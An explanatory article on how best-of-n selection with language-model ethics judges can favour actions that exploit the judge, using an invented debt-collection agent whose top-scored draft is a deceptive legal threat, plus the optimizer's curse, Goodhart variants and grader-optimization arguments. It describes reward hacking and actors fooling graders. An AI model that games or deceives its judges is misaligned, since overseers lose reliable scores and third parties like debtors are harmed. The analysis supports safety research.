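# Optimization pressure on language-model ethics judges in best-of-n action selection

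## How an agent chooses actions by an ethics score

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps. It takes in information, acts, looks at the result and acts again. One proposal for making such agents behave ethically is to have them choose each action by an ethics score. The agent drafts several possible actions, a language model rates how ethical each one is, and the agent carries out the highest-rated one. Choosing the highest-scoring of n drafts is called best-of-n selection. The model that drafts the actions is the generator, the model that rates them is the ethics judge, and the number of drafts per decision, n, is the search breadth.

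The proposal's weak point is that any judge makes mistakes, and always choosing the highest-rated draft tends to favour drafts the judge has overrated. Widening the search gives the agent more good drafts to choose from, but also more overrated ones. A similar problem occurs with reward models, which developers train on people's preferences to give responses a numerical score. It is called overoptimization, and it means optimizing a score so hard that real quality stops rising or falls. How much this harms the ethics-judge design is disputed. No experiment published by December 2026 appears to vary the number of drafts an ethics judge rates inside an agent and check the winners against independent ethical ratings, so the evidence has to come from similar cases.

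### One turn of the loop

Suppose a customer owes $4,800 to a joinery workshop with five employees, and the invoice is 45 days overdue. The owner has asked an agent with access to the firm's email and accounts to collect the money. This case is invented, but researchers are already trying to give language models this kind of work. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) aims at models that negotiate with debtors on their own in real time. *Everyone is unique* (2026) introduces a public test based on real conversations between collectors and debtors, on which most existing models succeeded less than 75% of the time.

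The agent works in a repeated cycle called the agent loop, which *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) sets out as a short algorithm for agents that type commands into a terminal. At each turn, the agent has a context, which holds its instructions and everything that has happened so far. The generator draws N candidate actions independently from that context, with some randomness so that they differ. A selector picks one. The software executes it, the environment returns an observation, and the action and observation join the context for the next turn. The loop ends when the agent submits a solution, runs out of time or fills its context.

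In the workshop's case, the agent finds no reply to last week's email in the inbox and no payment in the accounts. The generator drafts four candidate actions. For each one, the software gives the ethics judge a short description of the situation and asks it to rate, from 0 to 10, how ethical the action is towards everyone it affects. This rating is the judge score. The table also shows how good each action really is and how far off the judge was, but the agent never sees these figures.

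| Candidate action | Judge score | True ethical quality | Judge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Send a polite reminder with the invoice attached | 7.5 | 8.0 | −0.5 |
| B. Offer to take the money in three monthly instalments | 8.1 | 8.5 | −0.4 |
| C. Write that the firm, out of concern for its five staff and their wages, must start court proceedings on Friday | 8.8 | 2.0 | +6.8 |
| D. Tell the customer's own clients that the customer does not pay its bills | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |

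Candidate C is a misleading threat, because the wages are safe and the owner does not intend to sue. A judge that compared the letter with the accounts might have detected this, but this one scored C higher for its caring tone. It gave a low score to D, which is just as bad but does not sound kind. C has the highest score, so the agent sends it, and the customer's reply or silence becomes the next observation.

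Real judges take several forms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes pointwise scoring, where the judge gives one response an absolute score, as in the table; pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two; and scoring against a reference answer, which suits factual questions better than moral ones. The terminal agents in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling* use a listwise judge, which sees all the candidates at once and returns the number of the best. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, a specially trained verifier gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each candidate, and the agent executes the action with the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of inconsistent verdicts, but it would not have saved the workshop from C if the judge consistently rates a caring tone highly.

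### Where the design comes from

The ethical half of the idea came from work on agent safety. In 2021 David Shapiro, an engineer, designed an agent whose goals were plain English sentences: reduce suffering, increase prosperity, and increase understanding. Shapiro hoped a language model could apply these goals to situations nobody had planned for. Shapiro had already seen GPT-2, an early language model, suggest euthanizing everyone in pain when its only goal was to reduce suffering. The other two goals were meant to counterbalance the first, and all three were meant to guide the agent, not to be maximized. A later version, described in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023), puts moral reasoning in its own layer, the Aspirational Layer, at the top of a six-layer agent, where it can monitor and correct the layers below.

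Seth Herd proposed reviewing an agent's plans before it acts on them. Originally, a script would ask a fresh copy of the language model, one that had not helped make the plan, how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. The script would average the model's risk estimates and, if the risk was too high, send the plan back for changes or fetch a human. Herd's later essay *System 2 alignment* describes this version as somewhat out of date, since developers may now train a model to review its own actions instead of scripting the review. The essay keeps the core of the proposal, which is to check each tool call beforehand against a constitution written by people, with more scrutiny for more important decisions. Herd expects such checks in practice because developers will want agents to review their plans anyway, to avoid wasted money and embarrassing mistakes, and adding ethical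 questions to that review takes little extra work.

*An LLM-based "exemplary actor"* (Leventov, 2023) describes a more demanding procedure. The agent drafts a plan and explains why it is the best one. It then loads a textbook into the model's context and asks for a critique of the plan from that textbook's point of view. If the critique is forced or trivial, the agent discards it; otherwise, it rewrites the plan. It does this for every textbook on its list, including one on ethics, and repeats the cycle until no textbook leads to another change. Leventov acknowledges that there is no satisfactory scientific theory of ethics to put in the textbook, and that rounds of criticism in ordinary language might still leave a plan that does not conform to the theory.

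None of these three designs, as first described, simply takes the action with the highest ethics score. The practice of taking the highest-scoring action comes from work on making agents more capable. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that when a model scored the candidate actions at each step, increasing the number of candidates from one to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Such gains give designers a good reason, unrelated to ethics, to generate more candidates. Once an agent drafts and scores nine actions at each step, adding an ethics question to the judge's prompt is a small change.

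At least one published prompt already includes safety and compliance among the criteria for choosing an agent's next action. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), a model chooses the best of three candidate actions using these two criteria along with progress, correctness and information gain. To guard against prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction, the prompt labels the history and candidates as untrusted data and tells the model to ignore any request in them to favour a candidate. The model must return exactly one of the three candidates, even if all three are bad.

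### Picking, vetoing and revising

An agent does not always have to take the top-scoring action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) divides an agent's decisions into proposing, evaluating, selecting and executing actions. At the selection step, the agent can reject every candidate and go back for new proposals. It can also draw a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn, which is known as soft best-of-n. At the workshop, an agent using this method would sometimes send the instalment offer, whereas strict best-of-n always sends the threat.

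A judge with a veto can only block actions. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) describes a separate "Superego" agent that intercepts a plan or the next action before it can have any outside effect and checks it against rules the user has chosen, at a strictness the user has set. A judge with a veto only has to recognize bad actions, which looks easier than ranking good ones. But the agent then needs another way to choose among the actions that pass. If the workshop's threshold is 7, A, B and C all pass. An agent that then picks the action most likely to bring in the money may well pick the threat.

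Raising the veto threshold can lead to a worse outcome. At 8.5, the reminder and the instalment offer both fail and only the threat passes. If no candidate passes and the agent keeps drafting until one does, the veto becomes a search for a high score with no fixed limit on n.

Revising a plan in response to the judge's objections can also raise its score without improving the action. Suppose the judge objects to candidate D because it would damage the customer's reputation. The generator could drop the idea, or it could keep it and write that the firm is contacting the customer's clients "in a spirit of openness". If the judge favours that sort of phrase, the score would rise even though the action hasn't changed. Each round is another attempt to satisfy the same judge, so the number of rounds matters in much the same way as n. Leventov's loop could run for many rounds, because it stops only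 when the critics have no more changes to suggest. Its advantage is that critiques give reasons, which a person can read to see whether the plan changed or only its wording.

### Pressure without training or intent

A judge can be fooled by a generator that was not built to fool it. The workshop's generator, for example, has no information about how the judge rates letters. It writes a threat phrased as concern, quite possibly because people who chase debts often write that way. Suppose a letter like C turns up once in fifty drafts. An agent that sends its first draft will send such a letter about one time in fifty. An agent that writes fifty drafts and sends the top-rated one will send such a letter more often than not, because at least one is likely to be among the drafts and the judge rates it above the honest letters.

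The two cases use the same generator but differ in optimization pressure, which is how strongly the selection favours high scores compared with what the generator would produce without selection. C is a judge-exploiting candidate, meaning a bad action that gets a high score because of a flaw in the judge, whether or not anyone intended this.

Training is the more familiar way to apply such pressure. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) uses the term "preference model" for a model trained to give numerical scores to another AI system's actions or outputs, which is essentially a reward model. Training a generator against such scores changes the generator, which may learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates. Best-of-n selection leaves the generator unchanged and only filters its outputs. Its effect is therefore easier to undo, since setting n back to 1 removes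 it from the next decision. However, this does not recall the letter, and the threat is now part of the context from which the agent will write its next four drafts.

### What "true" ethical quality can mean

The true ethical quality of an action is how good it is by the standard the designers meant the judge to apply. Judge error is the judge's score minus that quality. These definitions require the designers to say which standard they meant, but don't assume that ethics has a single right answer. Auditing the agent then requires a gold standard, an independent measure of true quality that is never used in selection. There are a few candidates, and they can give different results.

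Experts can supply the labels. For *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), three philosophy specialists wrote checklists for three schools of ethics, which focus on duties, consequences and character. They used the checklists to rate proposed ways out of moral dilemmas, giving a full point for yes, half a point for "a bit" and none for no. Candidate C would score badly on duties and character because it deceives. It might earn half points on consequences if the money came quickly and the customer could easily afford it. The separate scores are worth keeping because an average would hide this difference.

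A judge can also score actions against a written code. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has model judges read the full record of what an agent did and grade its misbehaviour from 0 to 5. An agent that puts a performance target ahead of the ethical or safety limits in its instructions gets at least a 3 if this affects the correctness or safety of the results. A code makes audits repeatable, and a rule against threatening lawsuits the firm does not intend to bring would immediately settle how to judge candidate C. But the scores will also reflect any omissions in the code. Choosing a code is also a moral choice, which *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) makes explicit by scoring the ethics of an argument from 0 to 1 relative to the ethical tradition the user selects.

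The standard can also be what people think. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) compares models' praise and criticism with human ratings of 2,016 actions, which range from 0.12 to 0.98. Ratings like these show what people approve of after reading a short description, and someone who skims candidate C may be misled by its caring tone, as the judge was. To give a considered judgement, raters should know that the wages are safe and that no lawsuit is coming, and should have time to hear objections. That is slow and expensive, and some disagreement will remain. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the reminder or the instalment offer is the better act, so a judge that swaps those two has hardly made an error. Very few people would defend the threat once they knew the facts, so the choice of standard matters much less for candidates like that one.

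Whichever standard the designers choose, the audit is only as independent as the person or model that applies it. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, has a language model decide whether a piece of reasoning meets each criterion on a list, which is practical to repeat thousands of times. But if the auditing model shares the ethics judge's bias toward kind wording, it will also pass candidate C, and the measured judge error will be close to zero.

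## The statistics of picking the highest score

Even a judge whose errors cancel out over many letters will tend to overrate the letter the agent sends, because overrated letters are more likely to get the highest score. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in a 2006 paper and called it the optimizer's curse. If the errors are ordinary noise, considering more candidates still finds better actions, though they are not as good as their scores suggest. If the judge has a flaw that makes it overrate a rare kind of bad action, considering more candidates helps at first and then does harm.

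### The optimizer's curse

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that if a judge is right on average about each draft, the highest-scoring draft's score will on average equal or exceed its true quality. The proof compares this draft, the winner, with the draft of highest true quality, the best draft, which may be the same one. A draft's judge error is its score minus its true quality. The winner's quality is no higher than the best draft's, so the winner's error is at least its score minus the best draft's quality. The winner's score is no lower than the best draft's, so the winner's error is therefore at least the best draft's error. The best draft's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. The proof holds whatever the shape of the error distribution.

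To find the size of the effect, suppose each draft's true quality and the judge's error are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score is their sum, which has a standard deviation of √2. If k(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers, the winner's score averages √2 × k(n). Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's expected quality is therefore k(n)/√2, and its score overstates its quality by the same amount on average.

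| Drafts (n) | k(n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Here the curse means only that the chosen draft is worse than its score suggests. True quality keeps rising with n, but with diminishing returns. Quadrupling the number of drafts from 16 to 64 adds only 0.41 to true quality.

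When the judge is more accurate, more of the winner's lead over the average draft is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies a general version of this model to systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version. If quality has standard deviation s and independent errors have standard deviation e, the real share of the lead is s²/(s² + e²). With 16 drafts and errors half as large as in the table, the winner's quality averages 1.58 and the judge overstates it by 0.39 on average. With errors twice as large as in the table, the quality averages 0.79 and the overstatement 3.16, which is still better than choosing a draft without a judge.

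The table also assumes that the judge's errors on different drafts are unrelated. Hu and Tang's model includes an error that all the candidates share, which cannot affect which one wins. If the judge rates every letter two points too high because it has misread the customer's situation, the same letter still wins. A bias toward caring language can change the winner, because it raises the scores of only the letters that use it.

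Large differences in true quality reduce the curse too. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were evenly spaced, with estimates that had a standard deviation of 1. When the options were equally good, the average disappointment was 0.85. When neighbouring options were 1 apart, it was 0.54, and the best option had the highest estimate 73% of the time. At a spacing of 3, the figures were 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper gave much lower disappointments, such as 0.22 at a spacing of 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced these to an error in the simulation.) At the workshop, the reminder and the instalment offer are close in quality, so ordinary noise could easily swap them. The threat is six points worse than either. Noise of half a point, about the judge's error on the two honest letters, would almost never put it first,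 so something other than noise has to explain candidate C's high score.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and pull it toward the value expected beforehand. In the model behind the table, that means halving every score, which makes the scores correct on average, even for the winner. But halving doesn't change the ranking, so the agent carries out the same action with a lower estimate of how good it is. The correction changes the choice only when the judge is less reliable about some drafts than others and whoever applies the correction knows which ones.

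### Adding a rare exploit

Now suppose each draft has a 1% chance of being an exploit of the judge, with a true quality of −3 but a higher score than any ordinary draft. The other 99% behave as before. The agent then carries out an exploit whenever at least one of its n drafts is an exploit. If the drafts are independent, the chance that none is an exploit is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that the agent carries one out is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a general exploit rate p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n × p when n × p is small.

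The winner's expected quality is then 0.99ⁿ × k(n)/√2 − 3 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| Drafts (n) | Chance of carrying out an exploit | Average quality if exploits did not exist | Average quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 27.5% | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 1.66 | −0.55 |

The average outcome peaks at nine drafts. Each extra draft can raise the average by being the best ordinary action so far, or lower it by being the first exploit. The expected gain shrinks quickly, since beating eight earlier drafts is harder than beating two. The expected loss hardly changes, because each draft has about a 1% chance of replacing what the agent had with an action worth −3. The ninth draft's expected gain is about 0.040 and the tenth's is 0.034, while the expected loss is 0.037 for both, so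 the average starts to fall at the tenth. Beyond about 42 drafts, the agent does worse on average than if it had carried out its first one.

The judge's scores keep rising after the actual quality of the selected actions has peaked, so a developer who used those scores to tune n would keep increasing it. Experiments with reward models have measured this rise and fall in quality, using an independent measure to find where the decline begins.

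The risk also grows with the number of steps in a task. An agent that takes 30 steps and carries out its first draft each time has a 26% chance of at least one exploit. With nine drafts at each step, the best number for a single decision in this example, the chance is 93%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a later step can repair the damage, which an average quality of 0.70 per decision doesn't show.

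This result depends mostly on the assumption that no ordinary draft can outscore an exploit. Suppose instead that an exploit gets a fixed score of 3, which about 1.7% of ordinary drafts exceed. The chance of carrying out an exploit is then 11.5% with 16 drafts, peaks at about 17% with 46, and falls to about 1% with 256, because at least one ordinary draft in a set that large nearly always scores higher. Candidate C won with 8.8 against 8.1, but a really considerate letter might have scored 9. So it matters a great deal whether a judge's flaw gives bad actions high scores or gives them higher scores than any honest action could get.

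Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a related result for a much more general model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. This resembles the peak, but the theorem covers objectives that score outcomes and agents capable enough to find the best-scoring plan. An ethics judge usually scores a proposed action instead, and picking from a few dozen drafts is a weak search by comparison.

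### Goodhart effects at the workshop

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that produce this result. Searching over more candidates affects these mechanisms differently.

The optimizer's curse is the regressional kind of Goodhart effect. Selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for error. At the workshop, this would happen if a fifth letter were slightly worse than the instalment offer but happened to score 8.3. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest kind, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to beat, by the sort of correction Smith and Winkler proposed.

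In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the usual link between score and quality no longer holds. In ordinary business letters, a caring tone may be a fair sign of a considerate sender, and a judge trained on such letters would be right to reward it. In a letter almost entirely about the staff and their wages, which is outside that range, the same tone may be a sign that somebody is applying pressure. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. A test on a hundred typical letters could find only small, harmless errors in the judge, yet include nothing like candidate C. Best-of-n selection limits the problem because it can only pick something the generator wrote anyway, and the best of four is usually no more unusual than the generator's top quarter by score.

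Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. The customer might guess that an agent is reading the emails and describe writing off the debt as the only humane response. If the generator drafts that offer and the judge scores it highly, the customer has used the judge's error to get the debt written off. In Manheim and Garrabrant's small model of this, the adversary's goal is unrelated to the judge's score over all possible actions. But the adversary arranges for the judge to overrate the actions it wants, so its goal and the score are correlated among the high-scoring actions, and the selection serves the adversary. In the worked example, p would then be whatever the adversary could make it instead of a fixed 1%.

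There is also a causal kind, in which the score rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper's experiments could not distinguish this from the regressional kind. They also left out adversarial effects, because the models were not capable enough to plan adversarial strategies, and the paper warns against extrapolating its curves to models that are.

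### Why heavy-tailed errors matter

How much of a very high score is likely to be error depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks at least exponentially as x grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extremely large errors are more likely than they would be with light tails.

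A draft with a score of 6 could have quality 3 and error 3, or quality 0 and error 6. Quality is standard normal, as before. If the errors are standard normal too, the even split is about 8,100 times as likely, because two moderately unusual values are far more common than one extreme value. If the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, quality 0 and error 6 is about 8.5 times as likely as the even split, so the high score is mostly evidence of a large error.

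*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers an agent that accepts any action scoring above a threshold, and proves how the expected quality of the accepted actions changes as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of quality, heavy-tailed, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than quality, expected quality returns to that of an unselected action, so selection has increased only the error. If the errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, expected quality rises without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

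El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a similar analysis to derive a rough rule for thick-tailed errors, based on the correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent for an ethics judge, they advise against selecting more narrowly than the top 49%, or roughly the best of two. A correlation of 0.99 would allow the top 14%, or about the best of seven, and selecting the top 1% safely would require 0.99995. These limits are far too strict for normally distributed errors, where quality keeps rising however narrow the selection. Because the limits depend so heavily on how the errors are distributed, an ordinary correlation is weak evidence of a judge's safety under selection.

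The reassuring half of the result by Kwa and colleagues requires errors to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed, and they say real errors do not seem to be independent. One of their counterexamples can be pictured as a judge that is perfectly accurate about very good and very bad actions but erratic about middling ones, with light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality. As the threshold for accepting an action rises, nearly every accepted action is a middling one that the judge greatly overrated, and expected quality goes back to average.

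Errors can be related to quality in worse ways. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the judge's errors average zero and have the same variance for every action, but the tails are thickest for the worst actions. Harder selection then drives expected quality down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a case in which large errors tend to come with low quality, and found that expected quality fell to its minimum. It fell faster when the errors had a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. For an ethics judge, the most useful thing to know may be which actions it gets badly wrong. A judge that makes its largest mistakes on well-phrased threats is more dangerous than one that makes them on polite reminders.

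There is little evidence about how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues used two openly available reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They could observe only the scores, so they had to infer the errors. They suspect that the overoptimization others had measured in reward models occurs because error and quality are dependent.

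A judge that rates from 0 to 10 cannot make an error larger than 10, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The ceiling also gives some protection. Suppose 5% of drafts are honest letters that get a 10, 1% are exploits that also get a 10, and the agent breaks ties at random. The chance that it carries out an exploit never exceeds one in six, however many drafts it writes. A judge that compares drafts with each other and always names a winner has no such ceiling. If it reliably prefers the exploit, the worked example applies again.

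### How far selection moves the agent's behaviour

Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the actions the agent takes after selection. It is measured in nats, and it is 0 when selection has not changed the probability of any action.

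For best-of-n selection, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Each draft has a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's possible drafts that score below it. A draft drawn without selection is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n drafts has rank u with relative likelihood n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 drafts must all score below it. The average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u, which is −1/n, and this gives the bound. The bound is 0.64 nats for four drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

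Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the generator can produce just two outputs, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound more generally and gave conditions under which it is exact, essentially that scores are continuous and never tie. The formula is also nearly exact when the generator rarely repeats an output, as when it writes whole letters, but it can be far too high for an agent choosing among three buttons.

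Selection can be unsafe even when the divergence is this small. In the worked example, four drafts raise the exploit rate from 1% to 3.9%, a shift that accounts for only 0.025 nats. Raising it to 47%, as 64 drafts do, accounts for about 1.5 nats. The divergence depends only on how much the probabilities change, regardless of what the actions do, so making a ruinous action four times as common counts the same as making an equally rare harmless one four times as common. Kwa and colleagues proved a stronger result for heavy-tailed scores: a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence as close to zero as one likes, by putting a tiny probability on actions with gigantic scores. Best-of-n selection would not necessarily find such policies, but a limit on divergence alone would not rule them out.

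Mroueh showed that if the generator's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average gain in score is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added a second limit for reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of responses. In their model, the gain in true quality grows with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the logarithm is the smaller of the two, more search brings no further gain in true quality, because the reward model contains no more information about it. A language model prompted to judge ethics has no such count of comparisons, but its information about the designers' standard is presumably limited too.

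A cruder argument gives a guarantee that holds for any judge, however easily fooled. The agent can carry out a bad action only if at least one of the n drafts is bad, so with a fixed generator the chance of a bad action is at most n times the chance that a single draft is bad. If one draft in a million is disastrous, choosing among nine drafts is acceptable as long as a risk of nine in a million per decision is tolerable. However, the rate of disastrous drafts is hard to know.

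### What the generator can propose

The peak at nine drafts depends on the generator as much as on the judge. If one draft in a thousand is an exploit instead of one in a hundred, the peak moves to around 60 drafts and the best average quality rises from 0.70 to 1.37. If one in ten is an exploit, the peak is at two drafts, and even there the average quality is −0.25. If the generator never produces exploits, the same flawed judge does no harm, however many drafts it scores.

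The best number of drafts also depends on how much the ordinary drafts vary in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, drawing more of them improves the best one only slightly, while the exploits are just as bad. The best number of drafts then falls from nine to two, and even with two the average quality is slightly below zero. Sampling with more randomness would increase the variety, but it would probably also produce more strange drafts, some of which may be exploits.

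*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) states explicitly that if the generator rarely writes good responses, n must be large to find one. Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-n selection with a well-chosen n is optimal under mild conditions, although too large an n still leads to reward hacking, their term for selecting responses that exploit the scorer. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the selected response is better than one from a comparison model. Win rate suits chatbots, but for ethical choices it doesn't capture how bad a response is, because a threat and a slightly curt reminder each count as one loss.

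The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ also assumes that p is the same in every situation, which is very likely false. Suppose the generator writes an exploit 20% of the time in one situation out of 20, and never in the other 19. The average is still 1%, but with 64 drafts the overall chance of carrying out an exploit is now 5% instead of 47%, and average quality is 1.42 instead of −0.55. Average quality no longer peaks and then falls as drafts are added. In 19 situations a wider search only improves quality, but in the twentieth every extra draft makes the outcome worse, and with 16 drafts the agent carries out an exploit 97% of the time. An experiment that reported only averages would make a wide search look safe for this agent, when it is unsafe in the situations where debtors are hard to reach and the firm is short of money.

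The value of p also changes during a task. Once the threat is in its context, a generator that continues in the same tone will write more letters like it, so p is higher at the next decision.

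## Arguments for and against maximizing a judge's score

Sampling more drafts does harm when drafts that exploit the judge are common enough and score high enough. AI safety researchers debated this danger before language models were good enough to act as judges. Some objected to any system that searches for the highest-rated plan, while others replied that the alternatives have much the same weakness. Much of the disagreement is over whether whatever writes the plans is aiming for a high score from the judge.

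### Siren worlds

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a malicious, superintelligent AI that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors. Any world they approve becomes real. The AI would design what Armstrong called a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. It could do this because any set of checks is far simpler than a whole world and can therefore miss a lot.

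Armstrong then removed the AI from the scenario. A siren world is among the possible worlds even if no one designs it, so a search for the world that inspectors rate highest can select it. Adding checks doesn't help much, because if a summary score, an automated test and a human inspector all have to approve, the search selects whatever best satisfies all three.

Armstrong argued that the highest scores would go to "marketing worlds", which may hide nothing but are designed entirely to appeal to the inspector. This could happen even if good worlds outnumber siren worlds, as one might expect, since a siren world needs both the misery and a means of hiding it. Suppose two superintelligences compete on a scale they both know. One has happy people whom it leaves alone, and the other has puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything. The puppets will probably score higher. The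 workshop's dishonest letters have a similar advantage over its honest ones, because they can contain whatever the judge likes best and aren't limited to the facts about the firm.

A commenter pointed out that even if the highest-scoring world is not the best one, it need not be worse than average. If score and quality were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the top-rated one would on average be as good as one picked at random. Armstrong's argument requires bad worlds to get the very highest scores, which the puppet example makes plausible but doesn't prove. The fall in quality in the worked example depended on the same assumption.

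### How wide to search

Armstrong proposed limiting the search so that it would likely include a good world but not a siren world. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no siren world, but they would probably include nothing good either, and Armstrong guessed that finding a good one might take at least a trillion. In the discussion, Armstrong supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, and suggested searching 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds. A search of 10¹⁰² would include about a hundred acceptable worlds and have a one in 10¹⁸ chance of including a siren or marketing world.

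The workshop's margin is much smaller. If half its drafts are good and 1% are exploits, five drafts have a 97% chance of including a good one and a 4.9% chance of including an exploit. If only one draft in ten is good, it takes 29 drafts to have a 95% chance of a good one, and the chance of an exploit rises to 25%. When both kinds are rare, good drafts must be at least about 58 times as common as exploits for any number of drafts to give a 95% chance of a good one and no more than a 5% chance of an exploit. A designer would need to know both rates to choose the number of drafts this way.

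Armstrong also suggested settling for a good enough world, chosen at random from all those the inspectors would accept. (Quantilization, a later proposal, also picks at random from the better options.) Siren worlds are chosen because they score highest, so they lose their advantage when scoring above the acceptable level doesn't improve a world's chance of being chosen. A commenter proposed taking the first acceptable world the search finds, and Armstrong agreed this was better than taking the best of a limited number.

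In the worked example, taking the best of nine drafts gives an average quality of 0.70 and an 8.6% chance of carrying out an exploit. Suppose the agent instead sends the first draft whose score passes a threshold that every exploit and 30% of ordinary drafts pass. Average quality is still about 0.70, but the chance of an exploit is only 3.3%, and the agent needs about three drafts on average. Setting the threshold is difficult, though. If only 10% of ordinary drafts pass it, the chance of an exploit rises to 9.2%.

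Armstrong's last suggestion was to search only realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future lead to about 33 million possible worlds, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them. But Armstrong called it absolutely crucial that none of the decisions involve switching on an AI that itself optimizes for the inspectors' approval. If one did, the small number of worlds would offer little protection.

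### An actor that wants high grades

In 2022 another AI safety researcher, Alex Turner, mainly criticized the kind of AI that Armstrong excluded. He objected to designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. He argued that if developers succeed in making the actor seek high grades, it will look for plans that fool the grader, because those plans can get high grades too. Turner called this grader optimization.

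Turner gave the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about how she would evaluate his behaviour. The two versions of the boy act alike at first. But as the second gets cleverer, he works out that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that keeps her son near the gym. He can exploit this to get a better evaluation, which the first boy has no reason to do.

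Turner also objected that the design sets two parts of one system against each other, with the actor trying to trick the grader and the grader trying not to be tricked. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. Turner expected the problem to be mild when there are only a few possible actions, but serious for a smart approval-seeking agent whose actions can be three-paragraph descriptions in English, which is about the length of the workshop's letters.

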